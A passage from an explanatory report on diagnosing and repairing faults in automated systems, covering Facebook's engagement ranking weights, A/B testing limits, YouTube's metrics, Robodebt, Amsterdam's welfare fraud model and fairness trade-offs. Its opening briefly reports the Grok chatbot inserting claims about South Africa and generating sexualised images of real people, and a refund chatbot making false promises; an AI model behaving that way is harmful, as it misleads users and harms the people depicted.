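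The pursuit of attention fits the July instruction to be engaging and the January images, but it doesn't explain why someone inserted claims about South Africa in May. The safety team's small size is also an incomplete explanation, because the team's job was to prevent major harms such as cyberweapons, and it may not have reviewed prompts at all.

Too little testing before release is a more plausible shared cause. xAI could probably have caught the May failure by running ordinary posts through the edited prompt, the July failure by doing the same with hostile threads, and the January failure by asking for a photo of a colleague in a bikini. The checks it promised in May concerned who could change the prompt, not what a change would do.

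The case is still not proven. Some of the evidence comes from anonymous former employees, and xAI did not answer the reporters' detailed questions. Staff had also warned managers about sexual images before January, so that failure may have come from a decision to accept a known risk, which better tests alone would not have changed.

### When to replace a block with a repair

Like a rollback, a block or an added instruction is often the right first response while the cause is unknown, and a team can remove it the same day if it does harm. Retraining has neither advantage. A company that builds its product on another firm's model may have no access to the weights, so a filter or an instruction may be the only fix it can make. OpenAI's instruction against goblins was a sensible stopgap.

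The trouble starts when a team treats the block as the end of the work. For the refund chatbot, the team might pass all refund questions to staff. On the day it does so, it should write down what failure the block is for, who is responsible for it, and when they will review it. The team should then replace or remove the block in any of these cases:

- A repair passes a private test with the block switched off. If 600 varied refund conversations produce no false promises, the true rate is probably below 0.5%.
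- The failure gets around the block or appears in another product, as with Grok's private chatbot and Google's Nest camera.
- A sample of blocked requests shows that the block now does more harm than it prevents.
- The team changes the model. An instruction that helped the old model may be useless or harmful with the new one, and Anthropic withdrew its length limit for Claude Code after four days.

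A team may also decide to keep a block permanently. Google's refusal to label apes is defensible because searching for apes has little value and a single mistake could be very hurtful. But a permanent block removes part of the product, and Google would still need to test the underlying software before using it in a camera or a car.

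## Changing what a recommender system rewards

A team that runs a recommender system can change how high posts rank without blocking any of them, sometimes by editing a single number. Facebook made a large change of this kind in 2018 to get friends talking to each other again. By the end of that year, its researchers had warned that the new formula rewarded outrage.

### How a feed ranks posts

Twitter's users write about 400 million posts a day, but each user reads only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. The company wants people to enjoy the feed and come back, but that aim doesn't determine which of two posts the software should put first. Software can, however, predict whether someone will click on, like or reply to a post. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli,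 Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes Twitter's formula of April 2023, which combined predictions of ten such actions, including lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

The weights in the formula determine how much each prediction counts. If a comment has a weight of 30 and a like has a weight of 1, a 1% chance of a comment counts as much as a 30% chance of a like.

All these actions are proxy metrics. *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) compares them by how faithfully they reflect what users value, how noisy they are, and how well they resist posts designed to provoke them. A comment takes more effort than a like, but people also comment because they are angry, and a publisher can anger them deliberately. Developers who find that one action is a poor guide still need something to count, so they often move the weight to another action with different faults. They also can't try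 every combination of weights, since ten actions with five possible weights each give nearly 10 million.

### Facebook's meaningful social interactions

Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook fell during 2017, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz quote a data scientist's later memo saying that staff "never really figured out why metrics declined". The teams eventually decided that video and other professional content was probably part of the problem.

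An employee's presentation in May 2018 suggested another possible cause, the ranking itself. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) summarises the presentation's argument that ranking hides posts from friends who share none of a user's interests, so users can add such friends without filling their feeds with unwanted posts. They end up with a large audience of acquaintances and share less about their personal lives. Other employees disagreed. If the argument was right, changing the ranking weights would not have removed the cause.

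In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the feed would favour interaction with friends and family. Publicly, he said the change was for people's well-being. He cited research that watching video passively was worse for people than interacting, and expected them to spend less time on Facebook. Internal memos and training videos gave a second reason, the fear that people who had stopped commenting and posting would eventually leave. The two aims often agree, since people may well leave an app that is bad for them, but a long exchange of insults keeps people commenting without improving their well-being.

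Facebook called its new metric "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. According to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, staff had little more than a month to choose the weights. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also used experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, to predict how much more their authors would post. The first version awarded these points:

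- A like earned 1 point.
- A reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry", earned 5, as did a reshare without added text.
- A reply to an event invitation earned 15.
- A "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30.

A comment was significant if it contained at least five different tokens, so "You are a disgusting liar" would qualify but "Congratulations!" would not. Facebook could then multiply the total by a number based on how close the people involved were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

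The survey was large, but the internal note on it doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. Many put little value on having their posts reshared, but reshares still earned 5 or 30 points.

Suppose 1,000 people see each of two posts. One is a photo of a new baby, and the other attacks a politician and starts an argument.

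| Post | Points from likes | From angry reactions | From significant comments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby photo | 200 × 1 = 200 | 0 | 10 × 30 = 300 | 500 |
| Political attack | 40 × 1 = 40 | 30 × 5 = 150 | 60 × 30 = 1,800 | 1,990 |

The attack earns about four times as many points as the photo with a fifth of the likes. A system that learned from these results would predict 0.5 points per viewer for similar photos and 1.99 for similar attacks. The closeness multiplier narrows the gap, but even if everyone arguing under the attack is a stranger and everyone responding to the photo is a close friend whose points count in full, the attack still scores 597 points to the photo's 500.

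### What the new weights encouraged

The change achieved some of what Facebook wanted. Tests in August 2018 showed that the fall in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved. Users also found posts from close contacts more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But when data scientists repeatedly surveyed users that summer, many said their feeds had got worse.

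The results also varied by country. Metz reports that in April 2018 Facebook found the metric was reducing daily use on Android phones in India. By the end of September, the company had switched 11 countries to a mix of MSI and more video.

That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best. BuzzFeed's "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Its posts about animals and self-care did poorly. Peretti had a commercial reason to object, because BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But a Facebook researcher checked his claim in November and found that BuzzFeed links got more clicks when the comments were more negative, as did links from other popular publishers.

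Political parties described the same incentive. According to an internal Facebook report from April 2019, a Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative because of the change. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Parties have a reason to blame an algorithm for their own negativity, but Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

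Evidence from outside the company is weaker. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study of local US parties. Total shares of Republican posts doubled relative to Democratic ones by the first half of 2019, although Democrats posted more often. The researchers thought Facebook's ranking could be responsible but could not confirm this without access to the algorithm.

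### The limits on repairs

Facebook's staff proposed several fixes. In April 2019 a data scientist suggested reducing the spread of "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. Staff later focused on "downstream MSI", the part of the formula that ranked a post higher if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. Reducing its influence on civic and health posts cut the spread of false content in early tests, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

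Anna Stepanov, who led the work, then asked Zuckerberg to extend it to other subjects. According to Stepanov's memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but Facebook would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". That condition would rule out many fixes that worked, because if a feed gets much of its MSI from arguments, showing fewer arguments will probably lower its MSI.

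Facebook also looked for signals other than engagement. Its *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (2019) describes asking people which posts they found worthwhile and which friends they most wanted to hear from, then using the answers in ranking. In August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

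### Demotions that changed nothing

Another fix was to halve the scores of posts that Facebook's software classified as harmful, so that they would rank lower. Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* that the average post scored a few hundred. But in 2019, a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit, and a few posts reached a billion.

Halving an ordinary post's score moves it down the feed. A post that scores 400 drops to 200 and falls below its neighbours at 300, but one that scores a billion drops to 500 million and stays at the top. Getting it below 300 would take 22 halvings. One employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working."

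Halving the scores of harmful posts failed to demote the ones likely to spread furthest. Counting the halved scores would not have revealed the problem, because the software had halved them all. The team needed to check where the demoted posts appeared in people's feeds. It could then have capped the scores or moved each harmful post down a fixed number of places.

### The angry reaction

In 2017, Facebook gave each of its five reaction emojis, which users could choose instead of a like, five times the weight of a like. It reasoned that choosing an emoji took more effort and showed stronger feeling. It also tended to give high weights to new features it wanted people to use. In a message reproduced by Nieman Lab (2021), one employee asked early on whether the weights would favour controversial posts over agreeable ones.

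| Period | Like | Angry | Love and sad | Haha and wow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| From 2018 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, first change | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From autumn 2020 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |

Many people used the angry reaction to show dislike, as Zuckerberg had once publicly encouraged them to do, but the formula counted it as a reason to show them more of the same. In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on posts with misinformation, abuse or low-quality news. Staff proposed lower weights for some emojis that July, but managers rejected a worldwide change at the last minute because they did not want to treat one emotion differently from another.

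When Facebook set the weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before. The change was a real fix because it removed a reward for content that provoked anger, and it did no measured harm to the business. Facebook could probably have had these benefits a year earlier.

The size of the improvement is unknown, and the change to the angry weight may not explain all of it. Around the same time, Facebook raised the weight on "love" and "sad" and stopped counting one-character comments, each of which had been worth 15 likes. The fix would also leave most of the invented political attack's score in place. Removing angry reactions from the score would take away 150 points at the original weight and only 45 at the weight of 1.5, while the comments would still earn 1,800.

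Some critics objected to how the press told this story. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* argues that the headline "Five points for anger, one for a 'like'" suggests that Facebook singled out anger, when all five emojis had the same weight. Reason (2021) points out that people clicked "love" about 25 times as often as "angry" (11 billion times a week compared with 429 million). A former member of Facebook's integrity staff warned in Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* that outsiders easily misread the leaked documents.

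The critics are right that Facebook did not set out to reward anger in particular. But the totals don't show that the weight given to angry reactions was harmless. Those reactions were rare overall and concentrated on bad posts, so they could strongly affect which bad posts spread while barely changing the average feed.

### Why A/B tests miss changes in what people publish

Before launching MSI, Facebook tested it at three strengths on some of its users. Such a test can show how people respond to a new ranking of today's posts, but not how publishers will respond once the ranking reaches everyone, because a publisher with 1% of its audience in a test has little reason to change what it writes. After the launch, publishers write for the new ranking, and their changed posts go to every user, including any small group Facebook keeps on the old ranking for comparison.

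In an example with invented figures, the old ranking shows posts in proportion to their supply, and the new one shows negative posts twice as often as positive ones. Before the launch, half of all posts are negative. Publishers then adapt, and the negative share rises to 80%, as in the Polish party's estimate.

| When the test takes place | Negative share of all posts | Negative share shown by old ranking | By new ranking | Difference in the test |
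|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 50% | 50% | 67% | 17 points |
| After publishers adapt | 80% | 80% | 89% | 9 points |

The typical feed has gone from 50% negative to 89%, a rise of 39 points, but neither test finds an increase of more than 17 points. The second test is more misleading because it runs when the feed is at its worst, yet makes the change look half as harmful as the first test did.

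Dividing the publishers into two groups doesn't easily solve this. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (2022) explains that a platform can give publishers different treatments only by showing each one's posts to part of the audience, and that publishers take time to adapt anyway. A test that divides both publishers and viewers leaves each viewer with fewer posts to choose from. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) examined such tests with no treatment applied and found that the design alone produced differences as large as typical real effects on measures of how people respond to new content.

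The same problem can hide a good fix. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) warns that a ranking that rewards careful work may look weak in a small test because nobody has yet had a reason to produce more of it. Launching a change in a few countries first and comparing them with similar ones for several months can partly address this. Polish political parties, for example, write mainly for Poles, so a test covering Poland would capture most of their adaptation. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives* proposes simulating publishers' responses before launch, while acknowledging that its model simplifies how publishers behave.

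### A bedtime reminder that increased late-night use

A/B tests are better at detecting harm within one person's feed. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign against late-night viewing on one of China's largest short-video platforms. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. For one week in 2022, the platform raised the ranking of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users.

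Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% compared with the other users, and total use rose by 2.18%. Some of the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign. Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities because it had rarely shown them celebrity videos. When those users watched a reminder, the recommender showed them more celebrity content, and they stayed up to watch it.

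The effect is surprisingly large, since only 18% of the group received a reminder and the boost stopped after the first one. Random assignment provides good evidence that the campaign increased use, but the explanation is less certain. Still, its designers had treated the videos as messages to viewers, while the recommender also used each view as information about what to show next. A team that judged the campaign by how many people watched a reminder would have called it a success.

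### YouTube's three metrics

YouTube has changed its main proxy metric more than once, according to *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021) by Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive at the company. Early recommendations relied heavily on clicks, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 YouTube moved to watch time, since people usually leave a video that doesn't deliver what it promised. But people can watch for a long time and regret it, so YouTube began asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and trained a model to predict everyone else's ratings. It calls the time people spend watching videos with four or five stars "valued watch time".

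The three metrics can each favour a different video. In this invented example, YouTube shows each video to 1,000 people.

| Video | Clicks | Minutes per click | Total minutes | Share of minutes rated four or five stars | Valued minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip with a misleading title | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 10% | 5 |
| Rambling conspiracy theory | 60 | 8 | 480 | 20% | 96 |
| Bicycle repair guide | 50 | 6 | 300 | 70% | 210 |

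Each change fixed a known fault in the previous metric. The ratings have faults too, because only some viewers answer surveys and a fan of conspiracy theories may give a video promoting them five stars. In 2019 YouTube separately began to recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules, which suggests that rewarding satisfaction alone had not solved the problem.

Critics also blamed YouTube's recommendations for leading people to extreme videos. Milli and colleagues cite later studies in which viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. Changing the metric would have little effect on viewers who were already looking for such videos.

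### Facebook's "disputed" labels

Facebook also tried to change how people judged false stories. In December 2016, it announced that it would label stories "disputed" when outside fact-checkers had found them false. Fact-checkers can examine only a small share of posts, so most false stories had no label.

In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed people true and false headlines, with warnings on some of the false ones. Compared with people who saw no warnings, those who saw them believed the labelled headlines less but the unlabelled false headlines more. Some seem to have assumed that a headline without a warning had passed a check. Marking true headlines as verified removed the effect, because a missing label no longer suggested that a story was true.

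When labels are rare, a small rise in belief in unlabelled false stories can outweigh the benefit of labelling. Suppose people believe 30% of false stories, and fact-checkers label 10 of every 100. If belief falls to 20% for the labelled stories and rises to 32% for the other 90, people believe an average of 30.8 of the 100 stories instead of 30. These figures are invented. The experiment measured reactions to a list of headlines, not to a real feed.

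After a year, Facebook replaced its red warning labels on disputed stories with related articles from fact-checkers, shown next to the stories. Facebook said that a red warning could strengthen the beliefs it was meant to correct, and that people shared false stories less when related articles appeared beside them.

### Experiments on engagement ranking

Recent studies have tested feeds without relying on a company's leaked documents. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 users and the ten newest tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then judged all the tweets without knowing which list each came from.

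The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the newest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. Users liked the ranked tweets slightly more overall, but they liked the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations less than the newest political ones. So the ranking was failing by users' own judgement on politics, the subject where it increased anger most.

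Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the tweets that users said they wanted, and it was less angry and less partisan. However, most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. Ranking tweets by what users say they want may therefore make a feed less angry but more one-sided. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and a platform with millions might find civil posts from the other side that users would welcome.

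*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap on X, formerly Twitter. The study compared the values that 715 Americans said they held with the values expressed in posts. The accounts people followed tended to share their values (average correlation 0.30), but the posts that X's ranking promoted tended not to (correlation −0.15).

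Replies may be part of the reason. Likes and reposts generally matched people's values, but replies matched them much less, probably because people also reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the actions in the study, but X's formula has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a like. Facebook chose a similar ratio for comments in 2018. Epstein and colleagues had only 961 actions from 149 people for this part of the analysis, and they say the explanation still needs a causal test.

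Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They used a browser extension to re-rank Facebook, Reddit and X for 9,386 people, some for as long as six months around the 2024 US election. A control group kept the usual feeds, and the others each got one of five alternatives. One alternative raised posts that showed curiosity or compassion and lowered insults.

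Together, the new feeds reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap in people's warmth towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, which would reverse about two and a half years of the long-term US trend. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so a less divisive feed need not reduce use much. Participants reported slightly worse experiences. The extension worked only on computers and could not change what publishers wrote, so a platform that adopted one of these rankings might see a larger effect.

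### How much ranking changes people's attitudes

Facebook has defended the 2018 change. A spokesperson told Fox Business that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that US political divisions had been growing since long before Facebook existed (*Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*). The company also said that interacting with friends and family was better for people than the alternative. Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company had staff working to limit the damage.

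Experiments during the 2020 US election support part of this defence. Academic researchers worked with Meta, Facebook's parent company, which had no power to censor their findings. They changed consenting users' feeds for three months, for example by showing the newest posts first or removing reshares. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, the changes greatly affected what people saw and how much they used the platforms, but did not noticeably change their political attitudes.

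These results are evidence against the idea that Facebook's ranking quickly makes its users more hostile, though Stray and colleagues did find a small effect. Neither result shows whether the 2018 change made parties and publishers more negative, because everyone in the 2020 experiments, whichever feed they had, saw posts written for Facebook's usual ranking. If the Polish party's estimate is right, a user who switched to a newest-first feed would still have found that four in five of the party's posts were negative.

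## Correcting automated decisions about people

Governments and hospitals also rank people to decide whom to investigate or help. A wrong score can put an honest family under investigation or leave a sick person without extra care. The fault can be in any of six places, and a fix in one may not correct a fault in another.

| Where the fault is | Example | A fix that would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal rule | The office calculates debts in a way the law does not allow | Clearer letters about the debts |
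| Label (what the model learns to predict) | A score predicts the cost of care when the hospital wants to find illness | Removing race from the inputs |
| Training sample | Half of the training cases were suspicious, but few real applications are | Better training for the staff who review flags |
| Weights | The model relies heavily on something more common among migrants | A higher threshold for everyone |
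| Threshold | The office investigates anyone with a middling score | Rebalancing the training data by nationality |
| Human review | Staff approve whatever the software suggests | A slightly more accurate model |

### When the rule is wrong

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, had a fault in the first of these places. The welfare agency Centrelink compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match and the person did not supply proof such as payslips, the software spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the result. But the law based benefits on what a person earned each fortnight.

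Suppose someone earns A$26,000 from July to December, then loses the job and claims benefits from January to June.

| | July to December (13 fortnights) | January to June (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Real income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

Averaging wrongly attributes A$1,000 a fortnight to the months on benefits, or A$13,000 in total. Under a simplified rule that cuts benefits by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, the software would calculate an overpayment of A$425 a fortnight and a total debt of A$5,525. The person reported everything correctly and owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight, so testing it on people with steady jobs would not have revealed the error.

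After many complaints, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies, reported on the scheme in April 2017. The report criticised unclear letters and an online system that was hard to use. Centrelink improved both but kept averaging incomes until November 2019. The Ombudsman's report did not settle whether averaging was lawful. According to the Royal Commission's 2023 report, government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the legislation.

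The better letters probably helped some people, because anyone who understood them and still had the payslips could correct the figures. The letters did nothing for people who had moved house or whose old employer had closed. To remove the cause, Centrelink had to stop raising debts without evidence of what a person had earned each fortnight.

*Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) explains that in February 2020 the court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch fraud detection system, did not strike a fair balance between detecting fraud and people's right to privacy. Developers could not have fixed this by retraining a model, because the fault was in the law.

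### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing a welfare AI system in 2019, the year a Dutch childcare benefits scandal became public. Over six years, the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, with the help of an algorithm that drew up risk profiles. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city tried to avoid a repeat. It consulted outside experts and tested for bias. It also dropped age and some other variables after a council of benefit recipients and advocates objected, though the council still wanted the project stopped.

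In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit people's homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted software called Smart Check to select the suspicious applications instead, so that investigators would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases.

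For *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Lighthouse Reports obtained the code for the algorithm, Smart Check, and had the city run tests on its own data. Smart Check scored each application on 15 features, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses, but not nationality, gender or age. It flagged any application that scored above 0.56. Its model, an explainable boosting machine, lets people see how much each feature adds to a score.

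The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation. If caseworkers had been too quick to suspect some group, the model could learn the same bias without receiving anyone's nationality.

In 2022 the city tried the model on about 11 months of recent applications. Investigators checked the flagged applications again, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men. The city also checked its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

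Whether the model was unfair to migrants depended on the measure. These are Lighthouse's figures for the first model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share: wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate: flagged, out of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate: wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

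The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse by the last. The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

To correct the bias, the data scientists reweighted the training cases by nationality. Among cases worth investigating, they gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, they did the reverse. This weakened the link between suspicion and features that were more common among non-Western applicants. On the 2021–22 applications, the two groups' false positive shares became almost equal. The city's internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

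Smart Check then screened nearly 1,600 real applications in a 2023 pilot. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. In November 2023 the city official in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot.

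As of September 2025, the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register listed the algorithm as out of use, but its text predated those results. It still said that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process and judged applications better than staff. A developer in another city who read it would draw the wrong lesson from the case.

### What reweighting did and did not cause

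The evidence does not fit well with the idea that the reweighting overcorrected the bias and reversed it. The city ran the original and reweighted models on the same 2021–22 applications, so the difference in results is a fair measure of the reweighting's effect. The reweighting removed most of the gap by nationality, but it also widened the gap in the false discovery rate and made the model worse for full-time parents, whom the original model was already more likely to flag wrongly. The city had not checked for bias against parents.

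The reversal appeared after the reweighted model had been finalized. The results for sex show this more clearly. The reweighting did not target the bias against men, which remained when the model was tested on the earlier applications but became a bias against women in the pilot. Something other than the reweighting must have changed between the two tests.

The threshold explains part of the pilot's trouble. A model trained on cases of which half are suspicious will give too many high scores when few real applications are suspicious. As a rough calculation, suppose that half of the training cases needed investigating, that 7% of real applications do, and that the two groups are otherwise alike. The odds implied by each score are then too high by a factor of about 13. A score of 0.56 would mean a 9% chance that an application needed investigating, and the city would have had to set the threshold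 at about 0.93 to flag only applications more likely than not to need it. The 7% is the share of people caseworkers flagged, and the share who should have been flagged could be quite different.

Lighthouse thinks a higher threshold would easily have reduced the excess investigations, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain. Moving a threshold can change the size of the gap between two groups, because their scores may cluster in different ranges, but there is no particular reason for it to reverse the gap.

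The remaining explanation is that the data changed. Applicants in 2023 may have differed from those in 2021. Investigators may also have judged the flags differently, and their judgement decided which flags counted as wrong. If they became more willing to clear Dutch applicants, the share of wrong flags among them would rise without any change in the model.

Some of the gap may also be chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women. If the model wrongly flagged 13.5% of the men and 16.5% of the women, a gap at least that large would appear about 9% of the time even if the model treated both alike. If it wrongly flagged 27% of the men and 33% of the women, a gap at least that large would appear about 1% of the time.

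The city could have separated these explanations with little extra work. It could have scored the pilot applications again with the first model to see whether that model had shifted in the same direction. If it had, the new applications or the new judgements were responsible. The city could also have recalculated the gaps at several thresholds to see how much the 0.56 threshold mattered. To test the label, it could have had a second investigator judge a sample of flags without knowing the applicant's nationality or the first investigator's verdict. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year for testing and refining.

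Groot Wassink's decision to stop was still reasonable. The model led to needless investigations of honest people and had little benefit. But stopping meant going back to the caseworkers, who were also known to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Nobody had shown that they were fairer than the model. As of June 2025, the city had postponed its promised report on caseworker bias several times.

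### Why the error measures conflict

Even a team that fully understood Smart Check could not have made it fair by every measure in the table. The reason is arithmetic. It needs four terms:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of a group that has the thing the model looks for, such as an application that needs investigating.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have it. The false discovery rate is 1 − PPV.
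- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people who have it whom the model fails to flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not have it whom the model flags anyway.

As with a filter that blocks requests, the number of wrong flags for each correct one is (1 − *p*)FPR ÷ [*p*(1 − FNR)]. By the definition of PPV, it is also (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV. Setting the two equal and solving for FPR gives

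FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

A group's false positive rate equals p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR), where p is the base rate, PPV is the positive predictive value and FNR is the false negative rate. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only the first factor differs, so their false positive rates must differ. With a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4, base rates of 50% and 30% give false positive rates of 40% and 17%.

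| Per 1,000 people | Group A (base rate 50%) | Group B (base rate 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Need investigating | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 60% | 60% |
| Do not need investigating | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but an honest person in group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged as an honest person in group B. The team could raise the threshold for group A until its false positive rate also fell to 17%, but this could make the groups unequal in two other ways. If the model then caught only 200 of group A's 500 real cases, 70% of its flags in group A would be correct, compared with 60% in group B, and it would miss 60% of the real cases in group A, compared with 40% in group B.

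Chouldechova (2017) published this equation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* to settle part of a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high score was equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were correct. Because 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended, a tool that satisfied Northpointe's test had to fail ProPublica's. Some critics said that ProPublica had set the threshold for "high risk" too low, but Chouldechova also found a large imbalance at the higher threshold they preferred.

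*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a related result for the scores themselves, with no threshold. It considered three conditions: a given score should mean the same probability in every group, the average score of people with the predicted trait should be the same in every group, and so should the average score of people without it. All three can hold only if the model predicts perfectly or the trait is equally common in every group. Even meeting them approximately requires being close to one of those two cases. The proof applies to scores assigned by people as well as by software.

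More accurate predictions can ease the conflict between definitions of bias, while reweighting or moving a threshold mostly changes who bears the errors. If a better model raised the PPV in the example to 0.8 and cut the FNR to 0.2 in both groups, the false positive rates would fall to 20% and 9%. That would narrow the gap from 23 points to 11, and flags would still be equally accurate in both groups. The proofs do not establish Lighthouse's stronger claim that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another.

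The equation also shows a limit of Amsterdam's goal, which was to equalise the false positive share between groups. That share equals the false positive rate multiplied by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the base rate. Lighthouse's figures imply base rates of about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch ones. If the share had been 15% for both groups, the false positive rates would have been about 28% and 38%. An honest non-Dutch applicant would still have been more likely than an honest Dutch one to face an investigation, even though the city's own test would have shown no bias.

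A base rate is only as accurate as the labels used to calculate it. Kleinberg and colleagues describe COMPAS as predicting future arrest, and arrests depend on where the police look as well as on who commits crimes. In Amsterdam, the rates came from staff judgements of what deserved an investigation. If those judgements were biased, part of the difference between the groups came from errors in the records, which no choice of fairness measure would have corrected.

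### A health score that predicted cost

A wrong label is easiest to find when the records also contain a better one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used such records to study a commercial system that American hospitals use to find patients with complex needs. These patients can join a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. At the hospital in the study, patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically, and doctors considered anyone else above the 55th percentile.

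The researchers compared 6,079 black patients with 43,539 white ones. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than white patients with the same score. If equally sick patients had been equally likely to qualify, the proportion of automatically enrolled patients who were black would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

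The system did not use race as an input, so removing race was not a possible fix. The model was also accurate at its task, which was to predict how much a patient's care would cost in the following year. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs, so the model would have passed a fairness audit that compared predicted with actual cost.

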